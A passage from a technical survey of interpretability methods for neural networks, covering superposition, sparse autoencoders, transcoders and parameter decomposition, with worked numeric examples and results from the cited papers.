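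| Active features | Activations of the two units | Readings for A, B and C | After a ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active alone, the ReLU removes the interference completely. Errors occur only when features coincide. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is

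3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The alternative is to give A and B one unit each and drop C. The best constant guess for C has an average error of p(1 − p). With p = 0.01, the triangle's error is 0.00015 and the error from dropping C is 0.0099, about 65 times as much. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and with p = 0.5 the triangle is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. Superposition therefore gives a lower error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

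Elhage and colleagues trained a model to see which of these options it would learn. The model compresses a list of features x into a smaller vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They gave it five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features were often active, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never benefited from storing more features than it had hidden dimensions.

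The models switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. To measure the sharing, Elhage and colleagues divided the squared length of a feature's direction by the sum of all features' squared projections onto it. For the triangle, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension per feature. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the average stayed at exactly half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity, because pairs of opposite directions worked well.

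The models tended to store features that often occur together at right angles to each other. When there was too little room, they sometimes stored only the sum of two such features, which made the two impossible to distinguish in later steps. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, the best solution can leave some features without a direction, even though directions can overlap. Whether it does depends on the data and the width of the layer.

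Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Nobody can check this directly, because measuring superposition requires a list of the true features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that such a list exists only for toy models, where the researcher wrote it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores many sparse features along overlapping directions, a second network might learn to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by reproducing an activation vector h from a small number of learned directions:

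z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, computes a strength for each entry in a long dictionary, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that leaves most strengths at zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each strength by that entry's direction, one column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Researchers train both on activations from a finished network to minimise

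L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength used, and a larger α leads to fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. Researchers also call the dictionary entries "features", although they disagree about whether these match the features the network uses.

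*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and the larger Gemma 2 2B. "Loss recovered" is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0% if it does no better than with the activations set to zero.

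| Model | Dictionary size | Entries active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 98.5% |

About 40 entries out of tens of thousands are thus enough to reconstruct most of what the model uses at one token. But the 98.3% figure makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline is a stream set entirely to zero, which ruins a language model. If the loss were 3 nats per token for the intact model and 11 with zeros, recovering 98.3% of the gap would leave a loss of about 3.14, which would raise perplexity from 20 to 23.

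Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model. A reader's summary of the paper gives the dictionary sizes as 1, 4 and 34 million entries, all for the middle layer. One entry responded most strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge. A forum review, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the work but objected to naming entries after their strongest examples, because most of the text that activates the bridge entry is unrelated to the bridge; labels of single neurons had the same weakness.

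### Imitating a layer's computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but doesn't explain how the network gets from one point to the next. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, again with few active entries. It is in effect a wider, sparser substitute for that layer.

Transcoders remove an obstacle that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues met in 2021, when they could not multiply out a model's MLP layers because of the nonlinearity. When transcoders replace those layers, each dictionary entry contains its own nonlinearity and the direct route between two entries is linear, so the connection from an earlier entry to a later one is a virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, used transcoders in this way to analyse how GPT-2 picks a greater number.

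A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Each entry reads the residual stream before one MLP layer but can write to the output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate direction for each. Leaving out the constants, the imitation of the third layer's output is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃z₁ + W₂₃z₂ + W₃₃z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the entries that read before layers 1, 2 and 3, and W₁₃ contains the directions that the first group writes to layer 3. Training fits all layers together.

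Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each add 1 along the same direction whenever the text is in French. Separate transcoders for each layer would need three entries, which a diagram would show as three steps. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single entry that reads the input to layer 3 and writes to the outputs of all three layers, so one part can span several layers.

The shorter description can also be wrong. Layer 4 might add its share only because it reads layer 3's output. In that case, blocking layer 3's output in the real network would also stop layer 4's contribution, while the single entry would still write to layer 4. Two networks can give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still work differently inside, so a researcher has to repeat important interventions on the original model.

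Virtual weights between learned entries bring back the problem of overlap. In the triangle, an entry that writes along A's direction has a virtual weight of −0.5 to any later entry that reads along B's, even if A and B have nothing to do with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. They consider them a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general. Attribution graphs, diagrams of what influenced the output on one particular prompt, largely avoid the problem because an inactive entry sends nothing, whatever its weights. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying such graphs. The price is that each graph explains a single prompt. (Researchers have since compared transcoders with methods that divide the network's own weights.)

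### Larger dictionaries find different features

The entries in an SAE's dictionary change with the dictionary's size, although early users hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues recount that Bricken and colleagues (2023) found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three entries in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. If the larger dictionary only added detail, the smaller one would still be correct, but less detailed.

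To test this, Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they called stitching. They sorted the entries by cosine similarity to their closest counterparts in the smaller SAE, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Adding entries with no counterpart above 0.7 mostly improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so these entries contained information it lacked. Adding entries with a closer counterpart mostly made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice. These entries had to replace their counterparts instead.

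Small sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. In one GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 entries of the next smaller dictionary. One of these new entries responded to "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault. Some of their entries combine several features, which the training objective encourages. Suppose a network represents "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that a blue square gives (1, 1). Two separate entries reconstruct this vector with strengths of 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2α. A single "blue square" entry along the diagonal reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41α. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with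 enough room can therefore do better on the training objective with nine combinations than with six basic features, even if the network itself uses the six.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right entry out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

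This is good evidence that many entries are divisible, but the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and a dictionary three times that size can approximate part of almost any vector, so the 55% would be more informative if compared with the result for random directions. A language model named the pieces, and it may describe a common theme where there is little in common.

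Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommended trying several sizes for the task at hand. This advice is reasonable for practical work, where someone who wants to find or suppress mentions of chemistry can choose whichever dictionary works best. The advice doesn't help a researcher who wants to count a network's concepts or be sure that none is missing.

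### Different training runs find different features

Even with the size fixed, the entries depend on the random numbers used to start training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) as finding that SAEs trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features. It attributes part of this instability to massive activations, which are extreme values that dominate a single direction of the data. Different runs reconstruct that direction with different entries, which can then appear at the top of a ranking by importance.

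Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each dictionary entry recurs when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted an entry as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but about 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%.

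| Type of SAE | Entries active per token | Variance explained | Entries that almost never recur | Entries that almost always recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a charge for strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most repeatable SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable entries as TopK and is only slightly less accurate. Training longer helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK entries still almost never recurred with ten times as much data as in the main experiment.

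The unstable entries matter less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable entries harmed both far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable entries are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. After brief training, new SAEs that started from the most repeatable entries of several runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the original SAEs.

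As a group, the directions of the unstable entries still lie mostly in a subspace that is nearly the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and 20 lay in one plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost every time, but directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane and divided it up differently.

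Hu and colleagues take this as a case where the stable thing to explain lies at a higher level than the single feature. In GPT-2, however, that higher level is not yet a convenient part, because the subspace of unstable entries is too large for a person to describe as one thing. The entries spread over roughly 59% to 65% of the stream's dimensions by the measure that Gerasimov and colleagues used. The invented example also does not prove that all unstable entries arise this way, as they acknowledge.

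### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts may not fit along a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found a cluster of SAE entries in GPT-2 that place the names of weekdays around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, each day is 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees past the one before. The first coordinate is then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday. Representing the order of the week therefore takes two directions, and moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees.

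A dictionary of directions can still reconstruct a circle, but it can do so in more than one way. For a quantity that varies smoothly around a circle, such as the time of day, three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point by combining the nearest two. A second run could learn the same three directions turned by 60 degrees, which work equally well. Each would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest direction from the first run, below the threshold of 0.7, so the comparison between runs would count all three as missing even though both runs had found the same circle. Gerasimov and colleagues credit Bhalla and colleagues (2026) with the general argument that runs should be expected to disagree when concepts have several dimensions.

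The circle is consistent with the idea that networks store features linearly, because it lies in a plane that a later layer can read with two weighted sums. But sometimes the plane and the shape within it are what needs explaining. A curved surface may need more dimensions, and a list of separately named entries would not show how they are arranged on it. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

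### Comparisons with simpler methods

An understandable label is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random, and automatic labels for some of the entries still scored highly when tested on new text. Heap and colleagues (2025) had also obtained plausible labels from random transformers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that repeatability distinguished trained from random networks much better, since few entries from the random network recurred across runs. However, an entry that recurs can still have no effect on the output.

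Good reconstruction isn't a reliable guide either. Saraswatula and Klindt (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) rescaled activations to vary equally in all directions before training SAEs on them. The SAEs reconstructed the original activations less well, but probes limited to a few SAE entries performed better.

Neurons compare better with SAE features than early SAE researchers assumed. Arora and colleagues found that neurons matched SAE features for compactness in their work on subject-verb agreement. Neurons also don't depend on the random initialization of a separately trained SAE, so two researchers who study the same model at least start with the same list of units.

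For a concept that someone can name in advance, a CAV takes less data than a dictionary learned by an SAE. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept to find that "arms" mattered most for recognising dumbbells, which matched earlier visualisations in which an arm was holding the dumbbell. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their main SAEs on a billion activations. Training on that scale makes more sense when the researcher does not know what to look for.

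## Dividing the weights instead of the activations, 2025 to 2026

A feature learned from activations shows what a network represents, but it is hard to connect to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. We can't tell from an SAE entry for chemistry which weights put that information in the layer or which later weights respond to it. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation, but with weights of its own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that the lack of a clear connection to the network's own weights makes it difficult to edit a model precisely or to predict how it will behave on a different kind of text.

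Researchers at Apollo Research, and later at the company Goodfire, therefore tried to split the weights themselves, an approach called parameter decomposition.

### Four demands on the components

Bushnaq and colleagues look for parameter components that meet four conditions:

- Together, the components add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them to process any one input.
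- On that input, removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component involves as little computation as possible.

Each condition rules out a useless answer. Without the first, the components could form a different network that gives the same outputs. Without the second, a list of single neurons would qualify, since their weights also add up to the whole. Without the fourth, we could call the entire network one component.

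The third condition rules out a lookup table. Suppose we make one component for each training text that reproduces the network's output on that text, then add a last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. Each text then needs only one component, although the components don't explain how the network works. This division passes a test that removes all the other components at once, but it fails when some of them stay in place, because they interfere with the one the text needs.

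### A weight matrix as a sum of pieces

In the current form of the method, every weight matrix W becomes a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with V and outputs the direction U multiplied by that number, as in the singular value decomposition that Ahmad and colleagues applied to attention heads. Unlike singular directions, the directions of different pieces can overlap, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents because a full component can combine several of them from different matrices.

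A 2×2 matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 0) can be split as follows:

| | Reads along V | Writes along U | Rows of its matrix | Output for the input (3, 3) | Output for the input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (6, 6) | (4, 4) |
| Piece 2 | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −2) and (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Whole matrix | | | (3, −1) and (2, 0) | (6, 6) | (8, 6) |

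The input (3, 3) is orthogonal to the direction that piece 2 reads, since 3 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 0. On this input we could delete piece 2, halve it or double it without changing the output. On (3, 1), deleting it would change the output from (8, 6) to (4, 4). A piece can also be idle because what it writes has no effect, for instance when the ReLU unit that receives it outputs zero with or without it.

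The same matrix can be split in more than one way. We could also split it by columns, into one piece that multiplies the first input number by (3, 2) and another that multiplies the second by (−1, 0). For the input (3, 3), these pieces contribute (9, 6) and (−3, 0), so both are necessary. If most inputs lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), the split in the table needs one piece for each of those inputs, while the split by columns needs two. So the choice between the splits depends on the data as well as the weights.

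### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component was a vector as long as the list of all the network's weights. For every input, they used gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output, added up the k most influential ones and ran the network with only those. Training minimised three losses:

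- the squared difference between the sum of all components and the original weights
- the difference between the original output and the output of the top k components
- a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which favours components that use few directions in few layers

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the 2022 model of superposition, where the method found one component for each feature. Another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

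Components of this size are impractical for larger networks, since splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require 280 billion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, introduced the rank-one pieces. A piece of a 768×768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the whole matrix.

The stochastic version also replaced the gradient estimate and the fixed k with a second network, which learns to predict how important each piece is for a given input. Its prediction g lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far training may weaken the piece:

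m = g + (1 − g)r

Here m is the strength at which the piece runs, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece always runs at full strength if g = 1 and can run at any strength from 0 to 1 if g = 0. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the strength is 0.7. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random strengths and pushes the values of g down. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

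*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the stochastic version to text. Its importance network used attention to take the other tokens into account, because the same word can matter more in one place than another. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" matters more for what follows than the first. In a small model trained to continue repeated sequences, the method recovered the two expected steps of an induction head.

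They then decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, which stated that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions of two pieces in the first MLP layer, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely. Suppressing the direction found for Woods did the same to "golf", but the model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

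Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial version, from April 2026, added two losses, one for damaging removals and one for pieces that do too many jobs.

| | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a part | all the network's weights | one rank-one piece of one matrix | one rank-one piece of one matrix |
| How the method chooses the parts an input needs | gradients, then the top k | a trained importance network | a trained importance network |
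| What happens to the rest in training | all removed together | weakened at random | weakened at random and in damaging combinations |
| Pressure for simplicity | penalty on singular values | rank one | rank one and a penalty on frequent use |
| Main test in the original work | toy networks | toy networks | a small language model |

### Removing parts in the most damaging way

Suppose piece A adds 5 to an output and piece B subtracts 5, and the importance network gives both a value of 0. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so these values would pass a test that removes all unneeded pieces together. Running each piece at a random strength changes the output by about 1.7 on average. The worst case is removing only one of them, such as B, which changes the output by 5. If training includes this case, the importance network has to mark both pieces as needed.

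The gap between random and worst-case removal grows with the number of pieces. If 50 pieces each add 0.1 and another 50 each subtract 0.1, setting their strengths at random typically changes the total by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removals alone, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the output worse than random. In the adversarial version, an optimiser searches for such combinations throughout training.

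This test can be too strict. When a network stores circuits in superposition, the idle ones still add small amounts of interference that normally cancel, as in the example with 100 pieces. An unrestricted search could choose removals that make this interference add up, so that every idle circuit looks necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the optimiser reuse its choices across batches of text during training, and across all the texts in a batch during evaluation. This favours removals that do damage in general over ones that do damage only because of a coincidence in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

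The other new loss discourages combining unrelated jobs in one piece. In some earlier decompositions, a piece seemed to do one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Counting needed pieces doesn't favor separating the jobs, since one piece needed eight times adds as much to the total as two pieces needed four times each. The new penalty grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed. If the penalty for a piece needed n times is n × log₂(1 + n), the single piece adds 25.4 and the two separate pieces add 18.6 together.

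### A small language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four transformer blocks and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 non-embedding matrices, which hold 28 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any one token position.

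| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Every piece at a random permitted strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Running only the pieces marked as needed raises perplexity from about 15 to 19. The loss looks worse when compared with training progress, since the original model had reached the same perplexity after 11.8% of its training (last column). Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an earlier SAE for GPT-4 reached only 10% on this measure, even though it replaced a single layer. Their comparison assumes that both models trained about equally efficiently.

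The decomposition only roughly meets the third condition. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so removing some combinations of "unneeded" pieces changes the predictions greatly.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with ordinary and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the weight pieces harmed prediction less under three ways of counting parts. However, they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations, which favours the pieces on a test of final output. When they trained both kinds for the same objectives, the pieces no longer had a clear lead, although they did better on objectives other than the one used in training. The comparison also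 left out neurons, which Arora and colleagues had found to be about as compact as learned features.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how coherent the pieces were by showing a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asking it to find the odd one out. When they ignored very low importance values, the pieces scored about as well as the entries of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

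The result for feature splitting is clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces. The number in use, counted more strictly than for the figure of 9,972, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while in the transcoders it grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The removal test explains the difference. If one mechanism were split into ten specialised pieces, only one of them might be needed on a given text, but training would also run the other nine at various strengths and spoil the output.

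Different runs can find different pieces even when the number of pieces is stable. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) compare decompositions of this model that started from different random numbers. For the best-matching pieces, the average cosine similarity was 0.51 between the directions they read and 0.48 between those they write. Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If a mechanism has several dimensions, two runs can divide it differently because the pieces only need to add up to it. SAEs trained by Gerasimov and colleagues similarly divided the same plane in different ways.

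### Attention computations that span several heads

Attention heads are precisely defined parts of the architecture, but one computation can be spread over several heads. A piece of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so it can capture the whole computation.

A head decides how much position i attends to position j by comparing a query from i with a key from j. When both matrices are sums of pieces, the score in head h becomes a sum over pairs of one query piece c and one key piece d:

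score = Σ (V_c · xᵢ) × (U_cʰ · R U_dʰ) × (V_d · xⱼ)

The first factor is the query piece's reading at position i, and the last is the key piece's reading at position j. The middle factor measures how strongly the two pieces interact in that head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Suppose the two readings are 2 and 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head, 0.2 in a second and 0 in a third. The pair then adds 3, 1.2 and 0 to the three heads' scores, so it affects two of the heads.

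Bushnaq and colleagues studied the six attention heads in the second block of their model. One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. The decomposition attributes this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both important at nearly every token. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and appears in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. This result is stronger evidence that the behaviour is spread across heads than the fact that most pieces have some weight in every head, because a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything there.

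Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", so the model can detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". The interaction occurs mostly in one head and less in a second. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### One prediction traced through the weights

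After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces needed for this prediction and used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influenced the next. Two routes contributed most:

- At "princess", pieces in the first MLP layer respond to words associated with women, among other things. The last attention layer then moves this information to "lost" by way of its general previous-token behaviour and raises the score of "her".
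- At "lost", pieces in the third block's MLP layer respond to verbs and raise the scores of pronouns.

Removing the piece that writes the result of the first route made "his" the most likely next word, which supports this part of the explanation. For the corresponding sentence about a prince, the main pieces on the first route were less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main pieces for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore predict "his" unless something indicates a woman.

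The two routes are only a small part of the computation. The search needed only six pieces to preserve the prediction with all the others removed, but it kept 150 when it had to withstand damaging removals.

| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces kept | With 6 pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Damaging combination | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

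With six pieces, the model gives "her" a higher probability than the intact model does, which suggests that the small circuit leaves out whatever supports other words. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many published circuits have this fault, because researchers rarely test them against damaging removals. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in the circuit of 26 heads through their completeness search. The six pieces may still be relevant, but failing this test shows that they are not a full account. The larger graph is also incomplete, since damaging removals still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

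### Editing the weights by hand

Because a piece reads one direction and writes another, a researcher can change what it writes without changing which inputs activate it. In the 2×2 example, replacing what piece 2 writes, (2, 1), with (0, 3) changes the matrix's rows to (1, 1) and (4, −2). The output for (3, 3) is still (6, 6), but the output for (3, 1) changes from (8, 6) to (4, 10).

Bushnaq and colleagues used such an edit to change how their model completes emoticons. They chose a piece in the third block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of "o", so that the model would tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

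Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix from examples. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. They chose the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it, and they describe the result as preliminary. They also measured success only where the chosen piece was active. Five other pieces respond to emoticons, so the scores don't measure how often the edit missed an emoticon.

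Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit in a model with 12 blocks. Programmers usually abbreviate the Python libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd". After the researchers swapped the writing directions within two pairs of pieces, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions for most other text hardly changed, even where it had expected "np" or "pd" for other reasons. Training had not optimised the pieces for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that they correspond to real connections. However, short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect general knowledge to be harder.

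*Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the 67-million-parameter model, got better results after restricting training to a single piece whose description mentioned only German. This is another small sign that descriptions of pieces can guide changes to the model.

### Cost, missing mechanisms and the problem of ground truth

The forum post that announced the 2026 results, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. The computation it requires is a reason for caution. Judging by the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, their importance network has about 540 million parameters, some 19 times the 28 million it helps to explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the approach would have to be scaled up by several orders of magnitude for the largest current language models.

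They reduced the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses for a chosen kind of text and leaving the rest of the weights in one large remainder. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces imitated the original fairly well on CSS but failed on other languages. Training must still include other text, because when Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a decomposition only on the numpy and pandas prompts, removing any of its pieces badly damaged the model's performance on other text. Christensen and Smith had also worked from two sentences, but found little effect on the unrelated facts they checked.

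A decomposition can miss backup mechanisms regardless of how much compute it uses. If either of two circuits is enough to produce an output, the pressure to use few pieces favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model they had forced to learn the same copying task twice, and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Someone trying to delete a fact from a model could then remove one copy and leave another.

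There is also no agreed measure of how simple a piece is. Bushnaq and colleagues use rank and frequency of use as substitutes, but have no reason to think these are the best choices. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone.

Researchers still don't know whether such mechanisms exist outside toy networks, which, as with superposition, are the only cases where they know the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling their components the true mechanisms requires accepting that a real network has any. The successful edits and the stable number of pieces support the idea that this model has separable parts. However, the weak agreement between runs and the damage from worst-case removals are evidence against the current pieces being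 those parts. There is also little independent evidence, since Sharkey is an author of both the 2026 method and the study that extended it.

A commenter on the forum post questioned the assumption that each part matters on only a few tokens, since the circuits most important for safety, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that the method can find parts in constant use, as it did with the previous-token pair, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that were all active on every token. The researcher also conceded that circuits always used at exactly the same times could not be told apart even in theory.

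## Reading a whole layer as words, 2020 to 2026

To interpret a parameter component or a dictionary entry, someone must work out what it responds to, and one layer can have thousands of them. Language models allow a quicker method because they already contain a table that turns a vector into words. Several methods apply this table to the residual stream at an earlier layer, with or without a correction, to produce a ranked list of words for the whole vector at one token position.

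### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The unembedding table W_U normally produces the logits from the last vector in the stream, after a rescaling step. The logit lens applies both steps to h_ℓ, the vector at an earlier layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to the blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020. The method is reasonable to try because each layer adds to the stream, so h_ℓ is still part of the final sum. It shows what the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing.

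The logit lens relies on early layers storing a concept along the same direction that the final readout uses. Suppose the readout takes "cat" from the direction (1, 0) and "dog" from (0, 1), but layer 5 stores "cat" along (0, 1), and a later layer moves it to (1, 0). The lens would show "dog" at layer 5. Belrose and colleagues call such shifts representational drift. They found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT Neo.

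Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a table A_ℓ and a list of constants b_ℓ:

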